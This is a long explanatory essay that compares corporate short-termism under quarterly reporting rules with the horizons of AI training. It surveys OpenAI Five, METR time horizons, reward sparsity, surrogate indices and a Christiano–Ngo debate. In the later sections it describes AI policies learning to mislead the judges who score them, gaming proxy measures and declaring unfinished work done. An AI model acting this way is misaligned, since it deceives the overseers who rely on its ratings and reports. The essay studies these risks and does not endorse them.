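Britain offers a direct but weak test of reporting rules. It required listed companies to report quarterly from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no significant change in investment when the requirement began. According to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, they also found no significant rise in investment or research among companies that later stopped. However, the required statements could be brief and contain few figures, so they may never have created much pressure. Fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing quarterly reports soon after 2014, according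 to the consultancy Stout's *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*, and those companies chose to stop. By 2017, about 40% of the 100 largest companies had moved to half-yearly reports, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

### The 2026 proposal to allow half-yearly reports

On 5 May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, proposed to let companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. A company that chose half-yearly reporting would file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones, along with its annual report, and could change its choice each year. Companies also filed half-yearly reports from 1955 until quarterly ones replaced them in 1970, according to the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), though the old reports contained much less detail.

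The SEC argues that letting companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly would reduce short-termism, and estimates that it would save each company about $198,000 a year. FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, agrees that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and adds that it attracts short-term investors. *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual* (2026), written by a group of academics and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, broadly supports making half-yearly reports optional.

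Most of the public comments seem to have opposed the proposal, though sources disagree on how many there were. The Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026) gives more than 5,000, while *200,000 Said No* (2026), a page from the Keep It Quarterly campaign against the change, claims more than 200,000, 99% of them opposed. Many of the comments were form letters. In a survey of over 2,500 members of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, about 70% opposed letting companies choose how often to report.

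Opponents make several arguments:

- Managers would still care about the share price. In an investor survey cited in another letter on the Harvard Law School Forum, 85% said that managers' incentives and pay matter significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting.
- Insiders would know more than outsiders for longer. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites research in which quarterly reports halved the time during which this gap can grow.
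- Companies might find it easier to hide fraud. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 8* (2026) criticises the SEC for analysing this risk so little.

The Committee also points out that US companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres while reporting every quarter. This shows that quarterly reports don't prevent all long-term investment. But investors can easily see data centres and have been rewarding companies for building them, so Stein's model wouldn't predict cuts to that spending. The Committee is also wrong to say that Stein showed reporting frequency doesn't cause short-termism, because his model has one report per period and never varies the length of the period.

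In November 2026, a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC's proposal overstates the benefits of half-yearly reports and understates their harms. The proposal is not yet a rule, and the SEC's page, last updated on 31 July, lists it as proposed. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published on 23 November, the law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of some of the SEC's pending proposals in early 2027.

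Even if the SEC adopts the change, it may provide little new evidence at first. *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, predicts that most large and medium-sized companies will keep reporting quarterly because investors expect it and many loan agreements require it. Britain had the same problem, because few companies changed their behaviour and those that did chose to do so.

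### How close is the parallel with training?

A manager's concern for today's share price has an effect similar to discounting. In the worked example, the manager treats $1.45 next year as worth $1 now, a discount factor of 0.69 per year, where shareholders would use 0.91. But a discount factor reduces the weight of all later rewards, including those that everyone can predict, while the manager's concern for today's price does harm only when investors can't see what the manager is giving up.

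Leaving a job is like truncation, because some of the costs of a manager's decisions arrive after the manager has gone. A manager who sells shares on leaving receives a price that reflects what investors expect to happen later, which resembles bootstrapping at a cut-off. A manager who earns only a yearly bonus receives nothing for what happens in later years, as when code treats a time-out as an ending. Managers also often know roughly when they will leave, like the hopping robot that could observe the time remaining and threw itself forwards at the end. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years in office.

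The closest match is between a share price and a value function. Both estimate future payoffs and can make a person or agent with a short horizon act as if they had a long one. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that if a good investment raises the share price at once, even a trader who sells the next day gains from it. This effect is weaker when prices swing for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, just as it is in training when the value estimate is poor.

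In an exact counterpart to Stein's result, training can leave a program making the wrong choice even though its value function is right about everything the program does. In the earlier choice between action A, with its late penalties, and action B, episodes again last 40 steps and γ is 0.99. Some episodes start late, from situations that the program's own earlier choices produced, and step 40 looks the same after either action. Once the program always chooses A, the value estimate for step 40 settles at −90.4, which is correct. But training would also use −90.4 to estimate B's value. It would score A at −50.5 and B at −60.5, and so favor A, although B is really worth 0.

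To correct short-sightedness, an estimate therefore has to change when the choice changes, as well as being accurate on average. In a company, this means that investors need to see what managers are sacrificing, which complicates the case for fewer reports. More frequent reports may increase the pressure on managers, but they can also make the share price a better guide. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation cites a 2026 study by Hillegeist and colleagues in which more frequent reporting made prices more informative, and companies that adopted it were more profitable for up to five years.

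Unlike a trained policy, managers can foresee the harm they cause. The executives in the 2005 survey knew that they would be giving up value. A tutor can learn to show answers without any idea of how this will affect the pupil, because training only has to make a rewarded action more common. Managers who foresee the harm can explain a fall in profits to investors, look for more patient owners, or refuse to make the cut. Investors can also anticipate what managers will do because they understand managers' incentives, and Stein's model depends on this.

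Earnings pressure also acts on managers much more slowly than training acts on a policy. A chief executive who stays for ten years publishes about 40 sets of quarterly results, while a policy may go through millions of scored attempts. Managers are also influenced by laws, professional habits and reputation, and other investors can take up projects that one company neglects. So the modest effects in the economy as a whole are little reassurance about trained systems, and the larger effects in some studies of companies can't be used to predict how short-sighted a trained system will be. Stein's model does show, for managers and trained systems alike, that even clever, well-informed evaluators can reward short-sighted choices if they can't see the choices themselves.

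## How much longer have trainable horizons become?

The tasks that AI systems can handle have become much longer in the past ten years. How much longer depends on the meaning of "horizon", which people use for at least four quantities: the number of steps in an episode, the time until the final reward, the time a person would need for the same work, and the delay before the real consequences appear.

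| Task | Steps | Time until the final reward | Working time for a person | Delay before the real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game of Dota 2 | about 20,000 | about 45 minutes of play | about 45 minutes | none |
| Fixing a software bug (invented figures) | 60 | 20 minutes | 4 hours | months, if the fix makes later changes harder |
| A session with the fractions tutor | 4 | under an hour | under an hour | up to twenty years, for the mortgage |

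The four agree fairly well for a game, because nothing that matters happens after it ends. They differ more in ordinary work, where progress on one may bring no progress on another.

### A game with 20,000 moves

OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It acted 7.5 times a second. OpenAI's researchers had expected such long games to require fundamentally new methods, but OpenAI (2018) reported that PPO was sufficient when run at a large enough scale. The system played 180 years of games against itself every day, or about two million games.

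During one training run, the engineers raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to about five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second. OpenAI Five beat the world champions in April 2019, and Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the final system. They convert the effective horizon into game time with

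H = T/(1−γ)

where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. Over ten months they raised H from 60 seconds to 840, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.99984.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20,000 moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.2% |
| 0.99984 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 4% |

Even at the highest setting, victory had only 4% of its full weight at the first move. The engineers therefore also gave rewards during the game, such as for collecting resources and killing opponents. In an earlier experiment with a simpler one-on-one version, OpenAI based rewards only on winning or losing. Training was about ten times slower, and the program reached the level of semi-professional players, below OpenAI's best one-on-one program.

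To test whether the longer horizon helped, Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents trained with longer horizons won more games, up to the longest horizon tried (6 to 12 minutes), though each increase helped less than the one before. The team later trained a second system from scratch and stopped before its horizon rose above 360 seconds. It still beat the original in over 98% of games, so the last increase, to 840 seconds, was not necessary for that level of play.

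Early in the project, the system learned from whole games, but by the time a game had finished, the data could be several hours old and the policy had changed thousands of times. Updates based on such old data were often useless or harmful. The engineers switched to sending data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, and used the value function to estimate the rewards after that. They also set λ in generalised advantage estimation to 0.95, so the direct credit for a later surprise halved about every 13 steps, which is less than two seconds. Nearly all the system's foresight over minutes must therefore have come from its value function, which could learn what leads to victory because every game ended and there were millions of them.

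### Measuring tasks by human working time

The best-known evidence on longer tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would take. METR estimates this time for each task, usually by timing people with the relevant skills. It then has the model attempt all the tasks, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

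In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that March. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes in January and about 294 minutes in a later copy of the data file, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

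The first two rows in the table below are from January, before the correction. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

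METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Since then, METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The measured horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The change of task set in January raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%.

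A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for models at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Difficulty rises steadily outside that range, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Most of that increase falls between 2 and 30 minutes, which may partly explain why the estimates have doubled faster since 2024.

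*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

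### A longer time horizon without longer episodes

METR's figures measure what a trained model can do, not the length of the episodes used to train it. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model may also manage tasks that are longer than any in its training. The hopping robot did this when it kept going for 5,000 times as long as its training episodes. A simple calculation shows how it could happen with software. Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is pⁿ, which equals one half when

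n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

This is the formula for the half-life of a discounted reward, with p in place of γ. A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has a horizon of 138. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, and engineers might reduce mistakes this much by training only on short tasks.

If every step carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it is about ten times as long. One reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third.

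Improvements outside the model can lengthen the horizon too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, survey 1,547 papers on AI agents and long tasks. They distinguish a model from its *harness*, the surrounding software that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed actions. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, without further training. They list separating the model's contribution from the harness's as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

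### How long are the training episodes?

AI companies publish their models' results far more often than the length of their training episodes, so the direct evidence comes mostly from research papers. The household tasks used to compare methods of credit assignment last at most 50 steps. The reasoning models trained with truncated PPO wrote answers of up to 24,000 tokens, which is slightly longer than a game of Dota 2 if each token counts as a step. If a step is instead an exchange with the environment, the game is 400 times as long as the longest household tasks. By either count, steps per episode have not grown the way METR's horizons have.

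The size of a model's context used to limit the length of an episode. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of steps in a task from the amount of text a model can attend to and from how long its memory persists. A harness can let a model with a short context work on a long task by summarising earlier steps, though the summaries may leave out something important.

Training can now extend across those summaries, so its horizon can exceed the length of text that the model can read at once. In web-search experiments by Yin and colleagues at Meta, one attempt may contain several segments, each starting from a summary of what came before. When the attempt ends, the program scores the final answer as right or wrong, and training applies that score to the tokens in every segment, including the summaries. Training can therefore penalize a summary for leaving out a crucial fact even when the failure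 occurs several segments later.

These experiments add steps to each episode, but the reward still arrives quickly. The training questions have known answers, and the model searches a fixed collection of documents, so the program can score each attempt as soon as it ends, without waiting to find out whether the answer was useful to anyone. Yin and colleagues trained on 747 questions for one test and about 1,000 for two others.

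### One bit for a day's work

Longer episodes make each reward more expensive. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one *bit* of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the attempt took a minute or a day. The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to this problem in essays on the training of language models in 2025. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

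−p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

which reaches one bit when p is one half and falls towards zero as the result becomes more predictable.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Bits per hour, 1-minute episodes | Bits per hour, 10-hour episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 28 | 0.047 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 4.8 | 0.008 |

Longer tasks are usually harder, so lengthening them tends to move training down the table and to the right. Suppose designers use GRPO with groups of eight attempts, each of which takes 10 hours and has a 1% chance of success. All eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing. On average, the designers need about 13 groups, or more than 1,000 hours of attempts, to get one that includes a success.

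Running attempts in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total amount of computing. Even with unlimited computers, a training run of 1,000 updates takes at least 17 hours if each update has to wait for a one-minute attempt, and almost 14 months if it has to wait for a 10-hour one. Designers can update the policy while attempts are still running, but then some of the data comes from older versions of the policy, a problem OpenAI Five also had. For now this is an engineering problem, but it becomes more serious when the reward depends on events that computers can't speed up.

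Designers can get more information from each attempt by scoring it along the way. If a programming task has 20 intermediate tests and each result is a toss-up given the earlier ones, the attempt provides 20 bits instead of one. Related tests provide fewer bits, because a program that passes one will probably pass the next. When there is only a final score, step-level credit methods help by making better use of the record of each attempt. Chen and colleagues find that researchers throughout the field are replacing single scores with denser signals, for both training and evaluation, because a single score becomes less informative as tasks get longer.

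Intermediate scores bring back the risk of the chess program that learns to take pieces but loses the game. Whoever decides what counts as progress at step 30 is forecasting the final result, and if the forecast is wrong, training still rewards the model for raising the intermediate score. Chen and colleagues are concerned that training and evaluation scores may rest on the same assumptions about progress, in which case an evaluation could miss the mistake that training taught. Denser rewards can therefore make a long task trainable by dividing it into shorter ones, without teaching the model much about consequences that appear only at the end.

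### Long tasks outside the benchmarks

Agents that do well on a single step can still fail over many steps. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from their goal. Vending-Bench, a test Andon Labs introduced in 2025, shows that this can happen even when every decision is easy. A model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some models made a profit in most runs, but all had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because they misunderstood when a delivery would arrive, and they rarely recovered. Much better models have appeared since, so those results are a poor guide to how often current ones fail.

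More recent evidence comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If short-sightedness is an engineering limit, the relative gap between near and far goals has to close. In these figures, the success rate on the longer tasks rose from 57% of the rate on the shorter ones in March to 76% in October, although the gap in percentage points stayed about the same, at 10 and then 11. The relative measure therefore supports the engineering explanation within a range of two to eight hours. The evidence is modest, because OpenAI estimated the success rates itself and its researchers may have given the agents different kinds of work in October than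 in March.

Agents' success rates varied widely with the kind of work, which a single time horizon does not show. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run the models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Forecasters who used a general index of capability to extrapolate METR's trend to newer models got estimates 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than those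 extrapolations predict.

Part of this gap comes from how METR measures human time. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, while researchers at OpenAI know their own code. Naam reports estimates that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would account for most of the gap, but the extrapolations would still be three or four times too long. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon was roughly ten times Naam's 80% figure. The ratio is similar for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. An agent can thus complete many long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones, and a company that can't easily check the results will care more about the unreliability.

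### After the tests have passed

Both METR's series and OpenAI's figures are good evidence that AI systems are learning to do work that takes people hours and has a result someone can check soon afterwards. METR's tasks up to November were self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that could be applied automatically. Its researchers found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which code can pass even if it is too badly organised to extend.

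METR's November update includes tasks without such tests. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well there because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the answer takes a long time to arrive, as with a decision about which research to pursue next.

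Christiano's "easily" and "soon" are separate conditions here too. METR's staff could judge a proposed evaluation within days, so METR's results on judgement cover work that is hard to score but barely cover work whose outcome takes a long time to appear.

Extending the trend would not change that. If a 12-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about two and a half years. A model could then do a year's worth of programming, perhaps in a few days, and automatic tests could score the program the day it was finished. But no one would know whether the program still served its users a year later until that year had passed.

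## Which limits would better algorithms leave in place?

A program's second year of use is one of many outcomes that no algorithm can bring forward. The argument that training will always underweight such outcomes has three premises:

1. Some goods show themselves only after years.
2. To train a policy to produce a good, designers need many observed outcomes of policies like the one they are training.
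3. No substitute for those outcomes is good enough.

If all three are true, training will keep favouring goods that appear sooner, however much its algorithms improve.

The first premise, that the good itself arrives late, is the easiest to support. The World Bank's Development Impact blog criticizes studies of schools and early childhood for typically reporting a gain of, say, 0.2 standard deviations in test scores, when the real question is whether the children will find better jobs and avoid poverty as adults. Nobody can observe that in a six-year-old. Many late goods do have early signs, and a child who will earn more at thirty may already read better at seven. These signs don't contradict the first premise, and the third premise covers whether they are reliable enough to train on.

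### Three corrections in thirty years

Designers who wait for each result before correcting a policy get three rounds of correction in thirty years if the reward arrives ten years after the action. If it arrives within an hour, they can make 8,760 corrections in a single year.

Parallel copies don't help with this delay. A million copies of the fractions tutor would show precisely how the first version turned out, and designers could compare many first versions at once, but they would still have to wait ten more years to see how the corrected version did. If they started a new group of pupils every year, some results would come in annually after the first decade, but each would concern a policy that was already ten years old. The theoretical results in which longer horizons need hardly any more episodes don't change this, because they concern the number of episodes, not how many years each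 one takes.

It is less clear how many late outcomes training needs, or whether they must come from similar policies. Records of people's decisions already exist, and Christiano thinks collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans is quite realistic. A system that already understands the world might need only a few examples to adjust what it aims at. But old records show how the pupils of human teachers fared, and a tutor trained on millions of sessions may teach in ways no teacher has tried. The records are more useful for learning which early signs predict late outcomes.

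### Predicting nine years from eighteen months

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement used to predict a late one, as when cancer researchers use the size of a tumour to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, a paper they first circulated in 2019, combine several such measurements. Their method needs two sets of data. The older set contains both the early measurements and the late outcome, and the researcher uses it to fit a formula that predicts one from the other. The newer set comes from an experiment whose late outcome hasn't happened yet. The researcher applies the formula to everyone in the experiment and compares the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't. In the simplest case, with two measurements,

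predicted late effect = b₁ × (effect on measurement 1) + b₂ × (effect on measurement 2)

where b₁ and b₂ come from the older data.

Suppose that in the records of earlier pupils, each extra mark on a fractions test went with 0.3 more points on a test of financial judgement at age thirty, and each extra mark on an estimation test went with 0.2 more. If a new tutor raises the two school marks by 10 and 5, the predicted late effect is 3 + 1 = 4 points. (These numbers are invented.)

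Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme whose long-term outcome they already knew. In the late 1980s, Riverside County in California randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set that result aside and tried to predict it from the first few quarters of employment, earnings and welfare payments, using a formula fitted to 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

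| Early data used | Estimate if the early effect simply continued (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside pushed people to take any job they could find, so the early effect was large and then faded. After six quarters, an estimate that assumed the effect would last would have been nearly double the true figure, while the index came within 0.3 points of it. If designers could rely on an index like this, they could make a correction every eighteen months instead of every nine years, or twenty corrections in thirty years instead of three. But building the index first required following people in the other places for nine years.

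The index does the same job as a value function at a cut-off, and it has the same weakness. The key assumption, called *surrogacy*, is that once the early measurements and a person's background are known, it makes no difference to the late outcome whether that person received the treatment:

Y is independent of W, given S and X

where Y is the late outcome, W the treatment, S the early measurements and X the background. If the scheme had given people a skill that began to pay only in year five, and that left no trace in their first six quarters, the index would have missed it. In the same way, a learner cut off at step 40 can't learn to refuse action A unless step 40 looks different after A than after B.

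The method also assumes that the older data and the new experiment are comparable. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) says both assumptions require the link between early and late outcomes to stay the same. Surrogacy requires it to be the same for treated and untreated people, and comparability requires it to be the same in the old and new data.

Athey and colleagues had all nine years of data, so they could test the assumptions. With measurements from only three quarters, surrogacy clearly failed. With six quarters, the remaining direct effect of the scheme was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. Comparability failed even with six, since later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early record. The estimate was still good, perhaps because an error shared by everyone cancels out when treated people are compared with untreated ones.

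Designers can't run these tests until they have the late outcome, and the assumptions matter a great deal. If Athey and colleagues drop the surrogacy assumption, their data from the first six quarters are compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points in employment to a rise of 12.4.

### What happens when training maximises a surrogate

Riverside's officials designed their scheme to get people into work, not to score well on an index. A reinforcement learning algorithm would search for whatever scores well. If the index were based on six quarters of employment, it would reward a scheme that paid employers to keep people on for exactly eighteen months.

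Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. If the older data come from informative advertisements, clicks predict sales. An advertiser who then switches to clickbait gets the clicks without the sales. They recommend using several measurements, such as clicks together with time spent on the seller's website, because a trick that raises one may not raise the others. Similarly, the tutor might gain 20 marks on the fractions test by drilling the kinds of question it contains. The formula would predict 6 more points of financial judgement at thirty, but the true gain might be zero. Using more than one test makes it harder to gain marks this way.

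An index that correlated highly with the late effect in past data can still lead designers to choose the wrong policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a proxy can correlate with a target even though the policy that maximises the proxy does not maximise the target. Suppose that for 999 of 1,000 candidate policies the index equals the true late effect, measured in standard deviations. The last policy games the index and scores 5, but its true effect is zero. The correlation between index and true effect is about 0.99, yet designers who pick the highest score will almost certainly pick the policy with no effect, although the best of the others has a true effect of about 3.2. The paper adds that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimised, and that the result depends on which policies are available.

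The best evidence that a surrogate can remain useful when it is optimised comes from a study of *The Boston Globe*. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) examined which digital subscribers should get a discount to increase long-term revenue. In the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, some paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The researchers predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits, and chose the discount policy with the highest predicted revenue. It did about as well as a policy chosen later using the true outcomes, and better than one chosen using short-term results alone. The researchers estimate that their approach earned the newspaper $4–5 million over three years.

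This policy controlled only who got a discount, so it had few ways to raise the index without improving the long-term outcome. A language model that can write anything to a subscriber has many more. Yang and colleagues also kept some of the discounts random to detect changes in the link between early and late outcomes.

Technology companies have a lot of experience with surrogates. At a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely turn out to be harmful later. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, engineers would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. The best available surrogate was often the early value of the measure the company cared about.

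The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including the quality of content:

- Facebook switched off several quality filters, such as the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

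In both cases the short-run number favoured the worse content. A system trained on that number would have learned to promote it.

Sigerson and colleagues also describe how companies can make their own surrogates unreliable. Engagement on day 7 may predict engagement on day 60 in past experiments, but if engineers then send every user a notification every seven days, engagement on day 7 rises for a reason unrelated to day 60. They warn that a surrogate learned from tests of notifications may mislead in tests of ranking. They add that learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has measurements, and that few companies have enough. They conclude that there is "no substitute" for a well-run long-term experiment. This supports the third premise for surrogates, but only in a moderate form, because the same experts found that short tests usually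 lead to the right decision. By "long-term" they also mostly mean months, so the Netflix figure can't show how often a two-week result would agree with one after twenty years.

### Simulators and judges

A simulator can run twenty years in an afternoon, so a good enough one would remove the delay. Simulators work well for walking robots because the laws of motion never change. A simulated pupil needs a rule for how skills fade, and small errors in that rule matter more over time. Suppose a skill really fades by 0.5% a month and the simulator assumes 0.25%. After one month, the pupil has 99.5% of the skill and the simulated pupil has 99.75%, a difference too small for any school test to detect. After twenty years, the pupil has 30% and the simulated pupil has 55%.

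This kind of error is harmless if it affects every policy equally, because training depends only on which policy is better. It does harm if, say, skills that pupils worked for fade more slowly than skills they picked up by copying, and the simulator makes both fade at the same rate. To get that difference right, someone has to follow real pupils for years or find records from people who did. The simulated hindsight in the shopping experiment avoided this problem because it only had to reveal an existing fact.

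Language models can also stand in for users. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that predicting a long-term outcome this way takes two steps. The model's simulated clicks have to predict people's actual clicks, which in turn have to predict what those people will do much later. Each step needs its own surrogate assumptions, so the combined prediction is harder to justify than either step alone.

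Designers can instead ask a person or an AI system to judge what an action will probably lead to. The judge can consider information outside a fixed list of measurements. For example, an engineer who knows that a notification went out on day 7 will distrust the rise in engagement that day, while the formula counts it in full. Sigerson and colleagues think decision-makers are right to adjust an estimate when they know how a new experiment differs from earlier ones. Many experts at the workshop distrusted complicated indexes because nobody could explain why the indexes had changed.

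Judgements about the distant future are hard to improve, though, because feedback on them arrives after the same delay. Someone who forecasts the next day's weather every day gets about 3,650 corrections in ten years, while someone who forecasts the effects of teaching methods ten years ahead has to wait that long for the first results. Judges learn about such effects largely from outcomes that other people have already waited for. A doctor can warn a young smoker about cancer because researchers followed earlier smokers for decades. Judges are therefore most reliable about actions that resemble past ones. An AI judge might know far more history than any person, but it would still find few precedents for pupils who grew up with an AI tutor.

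When a judge's verdict is the reward, training also favors behavior that misleads the judge into a better verdict. The shopping assistant learned to make customers too optimistic. A policy rewarded for a judge's ten-year forecast could learn to make the judge too optimistic in the same way, and nobody would find out for ten years.

### Can short tasks teach a system to handle long ones?

Surrogates, simulators and judges are all meant to provide a reward for late outcomes. Richard Ngo argues that training may not need one. He agrees with Christiano that it is very difficult to train systems on real tasks with long feedback loops, so he expects developers to teach good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and rely on the systems to apply it to slow tasks. People routinely do this when they start work in an unfamiliar field. They can understand a sophisticated goal from a verbal explanation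 and pursue it without first receiving thousands of rewards for it.

Ngo doubts that a system trained on short tasks would carry over a narrow goal, such as reducing *reported* crime, to long ones. Reducing crime reports over the next 100 minutes has very little in common with reducing them over ten years, so practice at one barely defines what the other involves. But the short tasks all require the system to follow an instruction. Ngo thinks systems are more likely to carry over a general habit of following instructions, which has no strong bias towards goals that are easy to measure.

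Christiano accepts much of this, and considers it quite plausible that systems will extend what they learn from 100-day horizons to 10,000-day ones. Training on tasks that last from one second to one month would already span six orders of magnitude, and going from a month to two years adds only a little more than one. But he denies that a system that generalizes to longer horizons will therefore generalize from measurable goals to unmeasurable ones. "Follow the instruction" and "do what the person giving the instruction would rate highly" both fit the training data, and both can extend to ten-year tasks. They lead to different actions only where the rater is wrong. A system that learned the second goal would plan carefully and far ahead to get a good rating.

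Ngo replies that early in training, a system has information about its instructions but may have none about ratings, so it would more naturally form goals about the instructions. He concedes that when following instructions conflicts with pleasing the rater, training rewards pleasing the rater. He also distinguishes feedback that is practical to use in training from feedback that people can gather once a system is in use, which can take years and involve whole academic disciplines. A system that isn't trained on this slower feedback has little chance to learn how to fool the evaluators who provide it. Christiano expects developers to close most of the gap between the two kinds of feedback, because they will look for training methods that also produce good results on the slower kind.

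This exchange also bears on the second premise. Ngo considers trial and error over years a weak force because it is so slow. With ten-year evaluations, thirty years allow only three rounds, so a policy has little chance to learn how to exploit the evaluation, just as designers have little chance to correct the policy.

Experiments so far support parts of both positions:

- The hopping robot worked far beyond its training horizon, but only in situations much like those it had trained on.
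- METR's and OpenAI's figures show models completing longer tasks, but not whether training on short ones was enough.
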